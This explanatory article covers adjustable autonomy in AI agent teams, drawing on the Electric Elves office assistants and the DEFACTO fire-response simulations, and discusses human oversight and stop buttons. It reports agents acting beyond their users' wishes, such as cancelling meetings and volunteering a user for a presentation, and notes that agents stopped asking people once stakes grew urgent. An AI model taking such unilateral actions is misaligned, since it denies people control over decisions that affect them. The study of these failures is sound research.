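# Adjustable autonomy for agent teams: how a team of AI agents decides when to involve people and when to act without them

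## What is adjustable autonomy, and what changes when agents work as a team?

Adjustable autonomy means changing, during a task, which decisions a machine makes itself and which go to a person. Much of the early work, in the late 1990s, concerned one person and one machine, such as an astronaut and a rover or an office worker and a calendar program. The problem becomes harder when machines work as a team, because a decision that waits for a person can delay the rest of the team.

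In *The Future of Disaster Response* (2005), Schurr, Marecki and colleagues tested a prototype called DEFACTO on simulated city fires. Several buildings burn at once, and the flames spread to neighbouring buildings unless fire engines contain them quickly. Each engine's software picks a fire and plans a route. It has information only about the engine's own surroundings, so it exchanges messages with the other engines. One human incident commander watches a map of the whole area and can assign engines to fires.

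Each engine's software is an agent, meaning a program or robot that chooses its own actions to carry out a task. The agents form an agent team, which means they share a goal, saving as many buildings as possible, and coordinate their roles to reach it. A role is one member's part in a joint task. Fighting a single fire is a joint task with several roles, such as checking for civilians, confirming that the gas and power are off, and spraying water. Some roles must be performed in a certain order, and some are useful only while a teammate is performing another. *Policy-Based Coordination in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Bradshaw, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) reserves the word "joint" for work with this kind of dependence. Engines that each fought a separate fire, with no need to coordinate, would be working in parallel.

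Roles require decisions, and often more than one party could make them. For example, either engine 4's agent or the commander could decide which fire the engine should go to. Handing the right to make that one decision to the other party is a transfer of control, and it can go in either direction. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes why such a transfer is risky. When an agent asks a person to decide, it has no guarantee of when an answer will come or how good it will be. It may not even know whether the person has noticed the question.

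In the fire scenario, the software makes the vast majority of coordination decisions and refers only key ones to people. For example, Schurr and colleagues say that the person who would enter a burning building to carry out a rescue should decide whether to accept that role. They want people to keep some decisions for moral or political reasons, and others because a person may understand the overall situation better than any agent.

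### Asking, obeying and stopping

Asking a person, obeying a person and being stoppable by a person are three different things, though discussions of human control often treat them as one. An agent asks when it sends the commander a question about which fire to take. It obeys when it drives to the fire she names. It is stoppable if she can halt the engine, whatever the engine is doing and whether or not the agent asked her anything.

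A team could ask about every fire and still weigh the answers against its own estimates. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) leans toward weighing human advice in this way. Such advice had sometimes lowered the performance of agent teams in disaster simulations, and the paper concludes that a team can neither "blindly accept" nor "blindly reject" it. A team could also allocate every fire engine without asking anyone, yet stop as soon as the commander presses a button.

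Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, lists separate powers for overruling a system and for halting it. In the European Commission's text, one point covers the power to disregard, override or reverse a system's output. The next covers the power to interrupt the system through a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. The safe state matters for fire engines, because halting one across the only access road doesn't make anyone safer. These requirements apply to high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment has moved the starting date for many of those systems to 2 December 2027.

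Anthropic draws a similar line in the constitution it published for its Claude language models in January 2026. Claude may object openly and decline work it finds morally abhorrent, but it should not use illegitimate means, such as lying or sabotage, to prevent an appropriate person from stopping or pausing it.

### In, on and out of the loop

Another common vocabulary sorts systems by how closely a person takes part. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article on military AI, gives the usual definitions. A human in the loop is directly involved in the process, a human on the loop oversees a process that otherwise runs automatically, and a human out of the loop (or off it) is absent. With the commander in the loop, no engine leaves for a fire until she assigns it. With her on the loop, the engines assign themselves while she watches and can step in. With her out of the loop, they act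 without her.

The labels mislead unless the speaker specifies which loop they mean. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, makes this complaint about much of the talk of humans "in the loop". The same commander may be out of the loop for choosing routes, in it for sending anyone into a burning building, and on it for the operation as a whole. The guide defines "out of the loop" as running without real-time human input, involvement or oversight, which is a fuller exclusion than the fire scenario requires. When Schurr and colleagues speak of excluding humans from the loop in extreme circumstances, they mean that humans no longer allocate the engines. A commander who has lost that decision could still have a stop button.

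A person on the loop may also have little control. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* warns that information and decisions will often move too fast for a person to intervene suitably. For example, a commander who needs a minute to read the map cannot correct an allocation that the engines revise every few seconds.

### Levels that change, and who changes them

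Designers have typically fixed a machine's level of autonomy in advance, or at best provided a switch between manual and automatic. In *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues (1998) called for systems on a crewed Mars base that could move among many levels while they operated. The level could refer to how complex a command the system can execute, how many of its subsystems run themselves, when it overrides a person, or how long it can operate alone. A rover needs little autonomy to carry out the command "go straight 10 meters" and much more to "find evidence of stratification in a rock".

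The rover also shows why the level of autonomy should change during a trip. A radio signal can take 40 minutes to travel to Earth and back, which is too long for anyone on Earth to steer the rover on a lengthy mission. A crew member on Mars could steer it, but that would waste her time while the rover crosses safe, uninteresting ground. She will want control when it reaches treacherous terrain or a rock worth a closer look, and even then she may want to control only the camera.

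A fixed level of autonomy causes problems whether it is low or high, according to *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018), a survey of how people work with large groups of robots. If the robots can do little alone, the operator does most of the work and may be overloaded. If they do nearly everything, she has too little to do and may lose track of the situation. She can also become complacent and miss a failure, and her skills can decline.

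The person, the software, or both can adjust the level of autonomy, and researchers use different terms for these cases. Hussein and colleagues follow a classification that calls autonomy "adjustable" only when the human changes it, "adaptive" when the software does, and "mixed-initiative" when both can. Dorais and colleagues call all of these adjustable, and Scerri and colleagues also apply the word to agents that vary their own autonomy. The wider sense is more useful for agent teams because the agents do much of the adjusting.

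A person who has to reassign decisions by hand must do it when she is already busy. Software that reassigns them may hand her a decision at the wrong time and without warning. People can reduce this second risk by setting limits beforehand. Bradshaw and colleagues describe doing this with policies, which are rules that permit, forbid or require certain actions. People can change the policies while the system runs. The policies are enforced outside the agent, so a faulty or malicious agent cannot exempt itself. The commander might forbid any engine to leave the hospital district without her consent, and let the team decide everything else.

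### The aim that a team adds

Any rule for transferring control needs a way to compare asking a person with acting without one. The usual measure is expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all the outcomes. The option with the highest expected utility is the best choice on average, though it may turn out badly in a particular case.

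Suppose a fire engine's agent picks the right fire 70 percent of the time. The right choice saves ten buildings and the wrong one saves two, so acting alone saves an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 buildings. If the commander picks the right fire 90 percent of the time, her decision saves an average of 9.2, minus any buildings the fire destroys while she thinks. Asking her is still better if the delay loses one building, which leaves 8.2, but if it loses two, the average falls to 7.2 and the agent should act alone.

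Older work on adjustable autonomy tried to balance two aims. One was to get the best decision by passing it to whoever had the better judgement or information. The other was to avoid interrupting people needlessly, because their attention is scarce and they may be unable to answer. Dorais and colleagues, who expected a crew of four to six to run an entire Mars base, combined these aims. They wanted people to be able to intervene as fully as possible while rarely needing to.

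A team adds a third aim, which Scerri and colleagues call maintaining coordination. Teammates should not sit idle or work against each other while someone decides. Suppose two fire engines must work together on a burning warehouse, one searching for civilians while the other sprays. The agent of engine 1 asks the commander whether to go, but she is busy on the radio. Engine 2 has already arrived, so both engines sit idle until she answers. Meanwhile, a third engine, whose agent has heard nothing, may set off for the same warehouse and leave another fire to burn. If the agent of engine 1 considers only its own delay and the interruption to the commander, it will overlook these effects on the other engines.

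### The early rules for asking

Under the rules researchers had developed by then, an agent chose only once whether to ask the person and wait or to act by itself. Scerri and colleagues write the first option as H, for human, and the second as A.

One family of rules relied on expected utility. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied it to LookOut, a Microsoft program that analysed the e-mail a user had opened and estimated the probability, p, that she wanted to schedule something. Let b be the gain from acting, rather than doing nothing, when she wants help, and c the loss from acting when she does not. Acting is worthwhile if p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, which means that p must exceed c / (b + c). If b is 3 and c is 1, the program should act whenever p is above 25 percent. LookOut could also open a dialogue to ask the user what she wanted. It acted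 when p was high, asked when p was lower, and did nothing when the expected benefit was too small.

Interrupting someone also does harm, and *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, also from 1999) shows how to weigh that harm against the harm of delay. Its models use evidence such as a computer user's calendar, her typing and the sound in her office to estimate what she is probably doing, and from that the average harm of disturbing her. The program compares this with the loss from leaving a message until she would have checked her mail anyway. For example, if an unread message loses 2 points a minute and she would look in ten minutes, an immediate alert saves 20 points. The program should send the alert if interrupting her loses 15 points, and hold it back if she is in a meeting and interrupting her loses 30.

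Simpler rules for when an agent should give up control use a single consideration. Scerri and colleagues cite work by Gunderson and Martin in which the agent gave up control whenever its uncertainty was high, and work by Dorais and colleagues in which control should pass to the user if a mistaken autonomous decision could do significant harm. In other systems, the agent asked when it lacked the capability to decide at all. The first two rules can make an agent ask too often. An agent that cannot choose between two equally good routes is very uncertain, but it has no reason to ask anyone. An agent that asks whenever an error could do harm will ask about nearly every fire, and fires spread while it waits. Expected utility accounts for uncertainty through the probabilities and for harm through the values.

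However, an agent that used expected utility to decide only once whether to ask had no next step if nobody answered. Scerri and colleagues object that LookOut did not address late or missing replies. This is slightly unfair, because LookOut did withdraw its question after a while, and little is lost when a question about one person's calendar lapses. A fire team cannot let a question lapse, because the engine has to go somewhere and its partner is waiting. If the commander's radio fails, an agent committed to asking leaves its role unfilled. An agent committed to acting alone may drive to the wrong fire when it could have gotten a better decision by asking. Scerri and colleagues saw both failures in Electric Elves, their research group's software assistants, when they tried rigid rules, first without a time limit and then with one.

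## How does a single agent plan when to ask a person and when to act?

The Electric Elves assistants began running in June 2000 in a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each member had an agent called Friday, which dealt with the other members' Fridays for her. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes its daily work. Friday tracked its user's location from her calendar, her computer activity, infrared signals inside the building and a GPS receiver on her handheld computer. If she seemed too far away to reach a meeting in time, Friday asked her whether to cancel it, delay it or let it go ahead without her, and then passed her answer to the other participants. It could also order her lunch and bid on her behalf in the weekly auction that chose a speaker for the group's research meeting.

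Late arrivals at meetings were the hardest problem. The user can usually predict better than Friday whether she will be on time, but she may be driving and unable to answer. If Friday decides without her, it may cancel a meeting she was about to join.

### The learned rules that failed

At first, the group let each Friday learn when to ask. Whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded a dozen or so facts about the situation, then asked the user what she wanted done and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program, C4.5, turned these records into two decision trees, which are branching series of tests. One tree predicted the action the user would choose, and the other determined whether Friday should take that action alone or ask her.

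Scerri and colleagues report that early trials went well. They then found that a Friday that had learned to ask would wait indefinitely for an answer while the other attendees wasted time in the meeting room. They added a time limit, so that Friday acted on its own prediction after five minutes without an answer.

With the limit in place, the system ran around the clock and made some dramatic mistakes. Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had overgeneralised from its training examples. It also volunteered him for a presentation he was unwilling to give. Pynadath's Friday cancelled the whole group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another Friday delayed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was applying its learned rule correctly, but the rule did not account for the nuisance to the other participants.

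More training data might eventually have produced better rules, but Scerri and colleagues thought it would take a very large amount. They concluded from the mistakes that Friday had to weigh the harm each error could do, because a wrong cancellation can do much more damage than an unnecessary delay. When a user was silent, postponing would sometimes have been safer than guessing. Friday also had to plan ahead, because one long delay annoys people less than dozens of short ones.

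### From a single choice to a strategy

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps that the agent follows until someone makes the decision. Some steps give control of the decision to a particular person or agent, usually for a limited time. Others are coordination changes, written D, which alter the team's arrangements to gain time, at some loss to the team. Examples include postponing the meeting, reordering tasks, and swapping roles.

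The notation lists the steps in order. H(5)A means that the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes, and then decides by itself. The Fridays with a time limit used this strategy, while those that waited forever used plain H. In HDHA, the agent asks, postpones the joint task if no answer comes, gives the person more time, and finally decides by itself. Scerri and colleagues often replace H with e, which stands for any entity that could make the decision, so the same strategy is also written eDeA. If a strategy shows no times, the agent takes each step at the time that gives the highest expected utility.

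A strategy lets the agent ask people it could not otherwise risk asking. It can first ask someone who has excellent judgement but is often out of reach, because it can take the decision back before the delay does serious harm.

A designer sets up a problem of this kind by specifying the joint activity, the agent's role in it, a decision the role requires, everyone who could make that decision, and the constraints that tie the role to teammates' roles. In Friday's case, the joint activity is the meeting, and Friday's role is to make sure its user attends on time. The decision is whether she will attend, and either she or Friday can make it. The constraint is that all the attendees arrive at the same time.

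The number of possible strategies grows quickly with the number of transfers. With three parties who could decide and a sequence of eight transfers, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible orders, before counting postponements or differences in timing. The agent therefore needs a way to compare strategies.

### The value of a strategy

Scerri and colleagues compute the expected utility of a strategy from four elements. The first is expected decision quality, EQ, the average value of the decisions a given party would make, before subtracting any loss from delay. It depends on how often the party errs and how much harm the errors do, and it can change as information comes in. The second is the probability, P(t), that the party will answer at time t. The third is the wait cost, W(t), which is what the team loses if the decision remains unmade until time t. It never falls as time passes, and it stops growing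 at a deadline, after which further delay does no more harm. The fourth is the coordination change, including the time it gains and the loss it causes the team.

Without a coordination change, a decision at time t is worth its quality minus the wait cost. The agent cannot know t in advance, so it averages over all the times at which an answer might come, giving each its probability:

EU = ∫ P(t) × [EQ(t) − W(t)] dt

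Under a strategy such as H(T)A, if the person answers before T, the team gets the value of her decision minus the wait cost up to that moment. If she doesn't, the agent decides at T, and the team gets EQ_A(T) − W(T).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user's decisions are worth 10 points on average and Friday's are worth 6. She takes five minutes to answer on average, and if she hasn't answered yet, her chance of answering in the next minute is the same however long Friday has waited. (Her response times follow an exponential distribution.) The wait cost is 0.1t² points, where t is the wait in minutes, so it is 0.1 points after one minute and 10 points after ten. There is no deadline.

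If Friday acts at once, the team gets 6 points. If it asks the user and waits however long the answer takes, the team gets 5 on average. A typical wait of five minutes loses the team 2.5 points, but now and then the user takes 15 or 20 minutes, and those long waits bring the average loss up to 5 points. If these were the only two options, Friday should not ask.

Friday does better by asking the user and waiting up to four minutes. The user has a 55 percent chance of answering in that time, and her decision is then worth about 9.6 points after the penalty for waiting. Otherwise Friday decides at minute four, which is worth 6 − 1.6 = 4.4 points. This plan averages about 7.25 points.

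Four minutes is the best limit. Each extra minute of waiting brings roughly a 20 percent chance of an answer that is 4 points better than Friday's own, an expected gain of 0.8 points. After t minutes, waiting loses the team 0.2t points a minute, which reaches 0.8 at minute four. From then on, the team loses more by waiting than it can expect to gain.

If the wait cost instead grows by 0.5 points a minute (0.5t), each minute of waiting still gains 0.8 points but always loses 0.5, so Friday should never stop waiting.

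| Strategy | Value if the wait cost is 0.1t² | Value if the wait cost is 0.5t |
|---|---|---|
| A (act at once) | 6 | 6 |
| H(4)A (ask, then act after four minutes) | 7.25 | 6.83 |
| H (ask and wait indefinitely) | 5 | 7.5 |

Both columns have the same user and agent and differ only in how delay hurts the team, but that difference is enough to make the worst strategy in one column the best in the other.

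### When to take the decision back

Scerri and colleagues proved three general results, or lemmas, that narrow the search for a good strategy. By one of them, a strategy should end with the agent taking control if, at some point, the expected wait cost of leaving the decision with the person indefinitely exceeds the advantage in quality of her decisions over the agent's. In the illustration, her decisions are 4 points better. If the wait cost is 0.1t², waiting indefinitely loses 5 points on average, so Friday should eventually take control. If the wait cost is 0.5t, waiting indefinitely loses only 2.5 points, so Friday should leave the decision with her.

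If each minute of delay adds the same harm and the chance of an answer in the next minute stays constant, an agent that was right to ask is right to keep waiting, even if the total harm could become very high. Taking control back makes sense when each minute adds more harm than the last, as it probably does when a room full of people is waiting or a fire is spreading.

The best time to stop waiting also depends on how quickly the person tends to answer, and it can be later for someone who answers faster. With a wait cost of 0.1t², Friday should wait up to 20 minutes for a user who answers in one minute on average, although it will almost never have to wait that long. For a user who takes 50 minutes on average, it should give up after 24 seconds. Response times differed this much among the Elves' users. Scerri and colleagues estimated that a user took an average of five minutes to answer a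 question on her office computer, an hour to answer one on her handheld, and two days to say whether she wanted to give a presentation.

This is why the five-minute limit sometimes worked and sometimes led to disaster. In the illustration, a five-minute limit is worth 7.21 points, almost as much as the best limit. But suppose Friday might wrongly cancel a meeting with the division director, a mistake so harmful that Friday's decisions are worth −20 points on average. A five-minute limit is then worth −2.4 points, while a half-hour limit is worth about 5. Scerri and colleagues reach the same conclusion with their own estimates. H(5)A does well when the agent decides about as well as the user, and very badly when the user's decisions are ten times as good.

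### When to buy time

A coordination change gives the agent another option when the person is silent. If the team postpones a task by v minutes at time s, and the postponement itself costs c, then a decision at some later time t is worth

EQ(t) − W(s) − [W(t − v) − W(s − v)] − c

The team has already lost W(s) by the time it postpones. The bracketed terms give its losses from then on, as if the clock had gone back by v minutes. In the text of their article, Scerri and colleagues reverse the signs of these terms, which would mean that the team gains by waiting. The signs are correct in their table of equations.

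Suppose the user in the illustration has not answered after four minutes, and the wait cost is 0.1t². Friday can decide now, which is worth 6 points, or delay the meeting by four minutes. A delay returns Friday to its starting position, worth 7.25 points, with a new chance of an answer. The four minutes of waiting have lost 1.6 points whichever option Friday chooses, so the delay is worthwhile if it costs less than about 1.25 points.

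In general, a coordination change belongs in a strategy only if it raises the expected value by more than it costs. With exponentially growing wait costs, Scerri and colleagues find that a change such as a delay helps most when the chance of a prompt answer is moderate. If the user is at her desk, she will probably answer soon anyway, so a delay gains little. If she is on a plane, the other participants suffer the delay and still get no answer. Delays are also useful less often when wait costs grow slowly.

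Two delays are not necessarily better than one. If every delay in the illustration subtracted half a point, Friday would face the same choice every four minutes and would keep delaying for as long as the user was silent, much like the agent that delayed one meeting almost 50 times. In reality, each delay annoys people more than the one before. If the first subtracts half a point, the second 1 point and the third 2 points, Friday should delay twice and then decide.

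The last lemma states that for any number of coordination changes, there is some combination of decision quality, response times and wait costs for which the best strategy contains exactly that many. Scerri and colleagues conclude from the three lemmas that no strategy is best in every situation, and that a complex strategy is not always better than simply asking or simply acting. The wrong strategy can perform very badly, so a designer has to understand the situation before choosing one.

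### Planning with a Markov decision process

The calculation so far assumes that conditions stay the same while a strategy runs. But a user may leave her office after Friday has asked her something, which raises her expected response time from five minutes to an hour. Scerri and colleagues therefore had each Friday plan with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. An MDP consists of the states the agent may be in, the actions it can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward or cost for each step.

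Each state in the meeting MDP recorded who had control of the decision, whether the user had answered, where she was, how long remained before the meeting, and whether anyone had already delayed it. Each meeting had 2,800 states, mainly because the designers divided time very finely. Friday could ask the user, delay the meeting by various lengths of time, cancel it, announce whether she would attend, or wait. Waiting is often sensible when the meeting is far off, because users can predict their arrival more accurately closer to the time.

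The probabilities come from the same estimates as before. When Friday asks a question, the probability that the next state contains an answer depends on the user's usual response time. If no answer arrives, the clock moves forward and the question stays open. The user may also move, for example from her office to the meeting room. If Friday delays the meeting, the clock goes back.

The reward includes the value of the meeting, plus an extra amount if the user attends. Friday loses points for keeping people waiting and for changing the schedule, and it loses more if a change affects many people. It also loses points for interrupting the user, and it loses more for sending a message to her mobile phone than for showing a dialog box on her office computer. A fourth delay of the same meeting has an infinite penalty, so Friday can never choose it.

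Value iteration, a standard method, uses this model to calculate the best action in every state. It first gives each state a provisional value. It then updates each value by finding the action with the highest total of immediate reward and expected value of the next state. It repeats these updates until the values settle. The result is a policy, a table that lists the best action for each state.

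Chalupsky and colleagues give an example of such a policy. If the user has not arrived five minutes before the meeting, Friday asks her what to do. If she is still missing when the meeting should start, it waits. If she is still absent five minutes later, it delays the meeting by 15 minutes without her approval. In the notation for strategies, this sequence is HD. A policy contains many such sequences, and the one that Friday follows depends on what the user does.

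### Rules that users could impose

After the Elves came into daily use, some people wanted a say in when their agents acted alone. A user often knows things about herself that the designers do not, for example that she always answers questions when she is in her office, but she probably cannot express this as a change to a table of probabilities. Scerri and colleagues therefore gave users a simple tool for adding constraints that forbid or require certain states and actions.

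Some users forbade their agents to move a meeting to lunchtime. Others forbade every action except asking when certain situations arose, so Friday had to ask them to decide. If a user forbids a state, the policy must have no chance of leading to it. The planner therefore also rules out earlier actions that might lead there, even if they look harmless on their own. If a user requires a state, the policy must be certain to reach it eventually.

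The planner puts the user's prohibitions first, her requirements second and expected utility last. If a prohibition and a requirement conflict, Friday obeys the prohibition and can tell the user about the problem. Scerri and colleagues proved that a policy built this way will respect the constraints whenever possible. The proof holds only for the model, so if the model wrongly gives an event zero probability, Friday could still end up in a forbidden state. These constraints are part of the agent's own planning, whereas Bradshaw and colleagues use a separate mechanism to enforce policies from outside the agent.

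Scerri and colleagues measured the effect of constraints by adding all ten distinct constraints that the Elves' users had set to a version of the meeting MDP with 2,760 states. The constraints eliminated 1,180 states and reduced the average number of permitted actions in the remaining states from 3.3 to 2.5. Planning took 28 percent less time, and 53 percent less in an enlarged version with 4,400 states. Constraints could not replace planning, because many strategies still satisfied all ten and no single user was able or willing to supply that many constraints.

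### Seven months of use

Scerri and colleagues report that ten people used the Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and that the Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of those changes without asking. For much the same period, Chalupsky and colleagues report nine users and 1,128 monitored meetings, of which the agents rescheduled 230 and people rescheduled 55. Neither article explains the difference. In both accounts, the agents did much of the rescheduling alone, but people still made a significant share of the changes.

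After the MDP replaced the learned rules, the Fridays never repeated any of the four serious mistakes. The model gave a wrong cancellation a large penalty, so Friday asked its user before it cancelled anything. It chose one long delay over a series of short ones because the total penalty was lower. Most of the remaining errors were small, such as asking a user a few minutes earlier than necessary.

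This is encouraging, but it is not a controlled test. The users were members of the research group, including the three researchers who wrote the article, and they compared the MDP only with the rules it had replaced. The new system also benefited from what the group had learned from the old one's mistakes. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that users' opinions are too subjective to show whether the agents made the best possible decisions.

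The agents also changed how people behaved. Some users began arriving a minute or two early so that Friday wouldn't decide they were late and delay the meeting. Others felt they had less privacy, because Friday monitored their location and posted it on a web page. The MDP's rewards covered waiting, rescheduling and interruptions, but not the discomfort of being watched. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), which looks back at what went wrong with the project, discusses privacy and office social norms alongside adjustable autonomy.

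Scerri and colleagues also compared the simpler mathematical model with the MDP's behavior. They calculated the expected utility of four strategies at three locations, both for a small meeting in which the user takes an active part and for a large one in which she mostly listens. They assumed that she stayed where she was.

| Meeting and user's location | A | H | HA | HDA | What the MDP did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
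| Small, in her office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDHDA |
| Small, away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 | DDHA |
| Small, at the meeting place | 14.8 | −200,000 | 39.2 | 39.1 | HA |
| Large, in her office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 | DDHA |
| Large, away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 | DDHA |
| Large, at the meeting place | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 | 23.5 | HA |

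The enormous negative numbers for H have no literal meaning. The model makes the wait cost grow exponentially, so a rare, very long silence outweighs everything else. In the other columns, asking first and then taking control back is worth more than twice as much as acting at once if the user is in her office. If she is away from the department and the meeting is large, asking adds nothing, because she is unlikely to answer in time and too many people are waiting.

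Ignoring the initial delays, the MDP's strategy has the highest value in its row or ties for it. Scerri and colleagues take this as good agreement between the simple model and the MDP. But four of the six strategies begin with two delays, which the simple model does not capture, so the comparison leaves out a good part of what the agents did.

The weekly auction for a speaker is a better test, because the group had not planned for what the model predicted. If conditions hardly vary from one decision to the next, a single strategy should be enough, without the MDP. The auctions met this condition because the cost of delay was the same each week and bids arrived in a fairly regular pattern. Scerri and colleagues replaced the MDP with three lines of code that implemented the strategy HA, and replayed the records of three past auctions. The two versions closed each auction at similar times. In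 one auction, the MDP stopped with 25 percent of the available time remaining and the short program with 26 percent. In the other two, the gap was six percentage points, which they describe as a matter of hours.

### Beyond the office

Scerri and colleagues generated random problems to find out whether complex strategies are useful elsewhere. Each problem had between 3 and 25 parties who could make a decision, each with its own typical response time and decision quality. One agent could always answer instantly, but its decisions were worse than anyone else's. In 70 percent of the problems, the best strategy contained more than one transfer of control.

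When delay did almost no harm, the best strategy was usually to hand the decision to the best decision maker and wait. When the harm grew quickly, it was usually best to give that decision maker a brief chance to respond, then let the agent that could decide instantly do so. Long strategies, with several transfers and coordination changes, were useful mainly between these extremes, and even those usually had fewer than eight steps.

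The 70 percent figure depends on how the researchers built the problems. They made the harm from waiting grow exponentially in every problem, which is the condition under which taking back control is worthwhile, and they always included an agent that could take it back immediately. If the harm had grown steadily instead, asking and waiting would have been the best strategy in more of the problems. The experiment still shows that settings other than the Elves' office can require several transfers of control.

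Scerri and colleagues also applied the model to an experiment by Goodrich and co-workers, who had measured how well remotely operated robots performed when their operator neglected them. Neglect hurt performance less when the robots had more autonomy. If a neglectful operator is treated as a person who is slow to answer, the model produces curves with much the same shape as the experiment's. But the researchers fitted the model to results they already knew, so the match doesn't show that it can predict such results.

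Another set of experiments varied the costs in the meeting MDP and counted the states in which the resulting policy had Friday ask. As the cost of changing the schedule increased, the number of these states rose and then fell. Friday could safely act alone when the cost was low, because its errors did little harm, and when the cost was high it could be confident that it should leave the schedule as it was. It had most reason to ask at costs in between, where the right action was least clear.

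The same pattern appeared when the researchers varied the penalty for keeping other participants waiting. When the penalty was high, Friday acted alone because a slow reply would have been too harmful, not because it was more confident in its own decision. This is worrying for a person who relies on an agent to ask about important matters, because the agent may stop asking when a great deal is at stake if the matter is also urgent. A constraint that requires the agent to ask would prevent this, but it would also cause the delay that the agent was trying to avoid.

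Small errors in the estimated costs had little effect on the policy at the values the Elves used. At other values, a slight change could alter the policy considerably, especially a change in how much a meeting was worth without the user. A designer who uses the method in a new setting would therefore have to check again how sensitive the policy is to such errors.

### What the model leaves out

The strategies give the whole decision to one party at a time. An agent that needs an answer quickly might do better to ask three people at once and take the first reply, but Scerri and colleagues left parallel requests for later work because the Elves did not need them. The agent also cannot combine a person's advice with its own estimate, or act provisionally and let her reverse the action afterwards. If she could undo a delay with one click, acting first would often be safer than it is in the model.

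The meeting MDP also assumed that any answer from a user was correct, although the mathematical model allows for people being wrong as often as the designer expects. If a user asked for a 15-minute delay, Friday planned on her arriving exactly when she had promised, even though people who are running late often misjudge how late they will be. The assumption probably did little harm in an office where users knew their own movements, but it is much riskier when the person has only a partial view of the situation.

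The model also treats each decision separately. If Friday sends its user ten questions at once, she will take longer to answer each of them, but the model calculates her response time for each question as if the others did not exist. It also leaves out other agents' plans. If one Friday is about to delay a meeting, another could avoid disturbing its own user about it, but neither takes the other's next step into account. Scerri and colleagues expected such interactions to make the planning much more complex. They are hard to avoid once a whole team has to decide when to turn to a person.

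## What is a team-level strategy, and how does it extend the single-agent kind?

When many agents share one person, their questions can overwhelm her even if each agent asks sparingly. Suppose 20 fire engines work under one incident commander, and each engine's agent asks her three questions an hour that take four minutes each to answer. One engine's questions take up 12 minutes of her hour, so five engines would fill it. The 20 agents together ask 60 questions an hour, which would take her four hours to answer. If she does nothing else, she can answer 15 of them, leaving 45 waiting when the next hour's questions start to arrive.

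Each of the 20 agents may have applied the expected-utility model correctly, estimating how long the commander takes to answer and finding that her better judgement was worth the delay. But her response time now depends on what the other 19 agents do. If every agent assumes she will answer in four minutes, they will send her far too many questions. If they all learn that answers take hours, they may all stop asking, leaving her idle when she could have answered 15 questions.

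Scoring each question for urgency and having the commander start with the highest score can also fail. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, prove that no ranking computed agent by agent always gives the best order. Suppose the commander can answer one question a minute. Engine 1 needs its answer within one minute and loses 2 points for every minute after that. Engines 2 and 3 each have two minutes of other useful work, after which they each lose 5 points a minute. If engine 1 and only one of the others are waiting, she should answer engine 1 first, and nobody loses any points. If all three are waiting, she should answer engine 1 last. Its answer then comes two minutes late and loses 4 points, but answering it first would make engine 2 or 3 wait a minute too long and lose 5. Engine 1's own situation is the same in both cases, so a score based only on that situation can't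 produce both orders.

### One fire under four strategies

In DEFACTO, the whole team holds a decision or passes it on as a unit. The planned sequence of handovers in a team-level strategy can include a step in which all the agents jointly have control, written A_T. Schurr and colleagues compared four strategies. Three of them, A_T, H and A_T H, are available to the team as a whole. They included the fourth, AH, in which each agent acts individually, for comparison.

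Suppose a fire breaks out in a pharmacy and engine 1's agent is the first to learn of it. Engine 1 is busy at another fire, but engine 6 is free a few streets away.

Under A_T, the agents decide among themselves. Engine 1's agent passes the pharmacy fire on to its teammates until engine 6 takes it. If every engine is busy, the agents still don't ask the commander, and the pharmacy burns until an engine becomes free.

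Under H, the decision goes straight to the commander. Engine 6 stays where it is until she assigns it, however obvious the choice.

Under AH, engine 1's agent considers only whether engine 1 can take the job immediately. It can't, so the agent passes the decision to the commander, who has to find out for herself that engine 6 is free.

Under A_T H, engine 1's agent passes the pharmacy to its teammates, as under A_T, and engine 6 takes it. The commander receives the decision only if the team fails to fill the role.

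The difference between AH and A_T H greatly affects her workload. In the example with 20 engines, suppose that 60 such decisions arise each hour and that each engine has a 10 percent chance of being able to take a given job immediately. If these chances are independent, the probability that none of the engines can take a job immediately is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent.

| Strategy | Who tries before the commander | Questions to her per hour | Minutes of work for her |
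|---|---|---|---|
| A_T | She is never asked | 0 | 0 |
| H | Nobody | 60 | 240 |
| AH | One agent | 54 | 216 |
| A_T H | All 20 agents | about 7 | about 29 |

In a real disaster, the chances would not be independent, because fires spreading at the same time tend to keep many engines busy at once. Under A_T H, the commander would then get few questions in quiet periods and a burst of them at the worst moment.

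Under A_T H, the team also chooses its questions differently than the single-agent theory would suggest. An agent like Friday, the office assistant, asks its user when her answer is likely to improve the decision enough to justify the wait. Under A_T H, the team asks when no engine can take the job. If engine 6 is free, it drives to the pharmacy, even if the commander knows that a hospital next to another fire needs it more. She never receives that decision, because the agents had no difficulty making it. AH sends her more of the decisions that she might improve, but also many that she wouldn't. Schurr and colleagues were surprised to find that AH sometimes did better than A_T H in their experiments.

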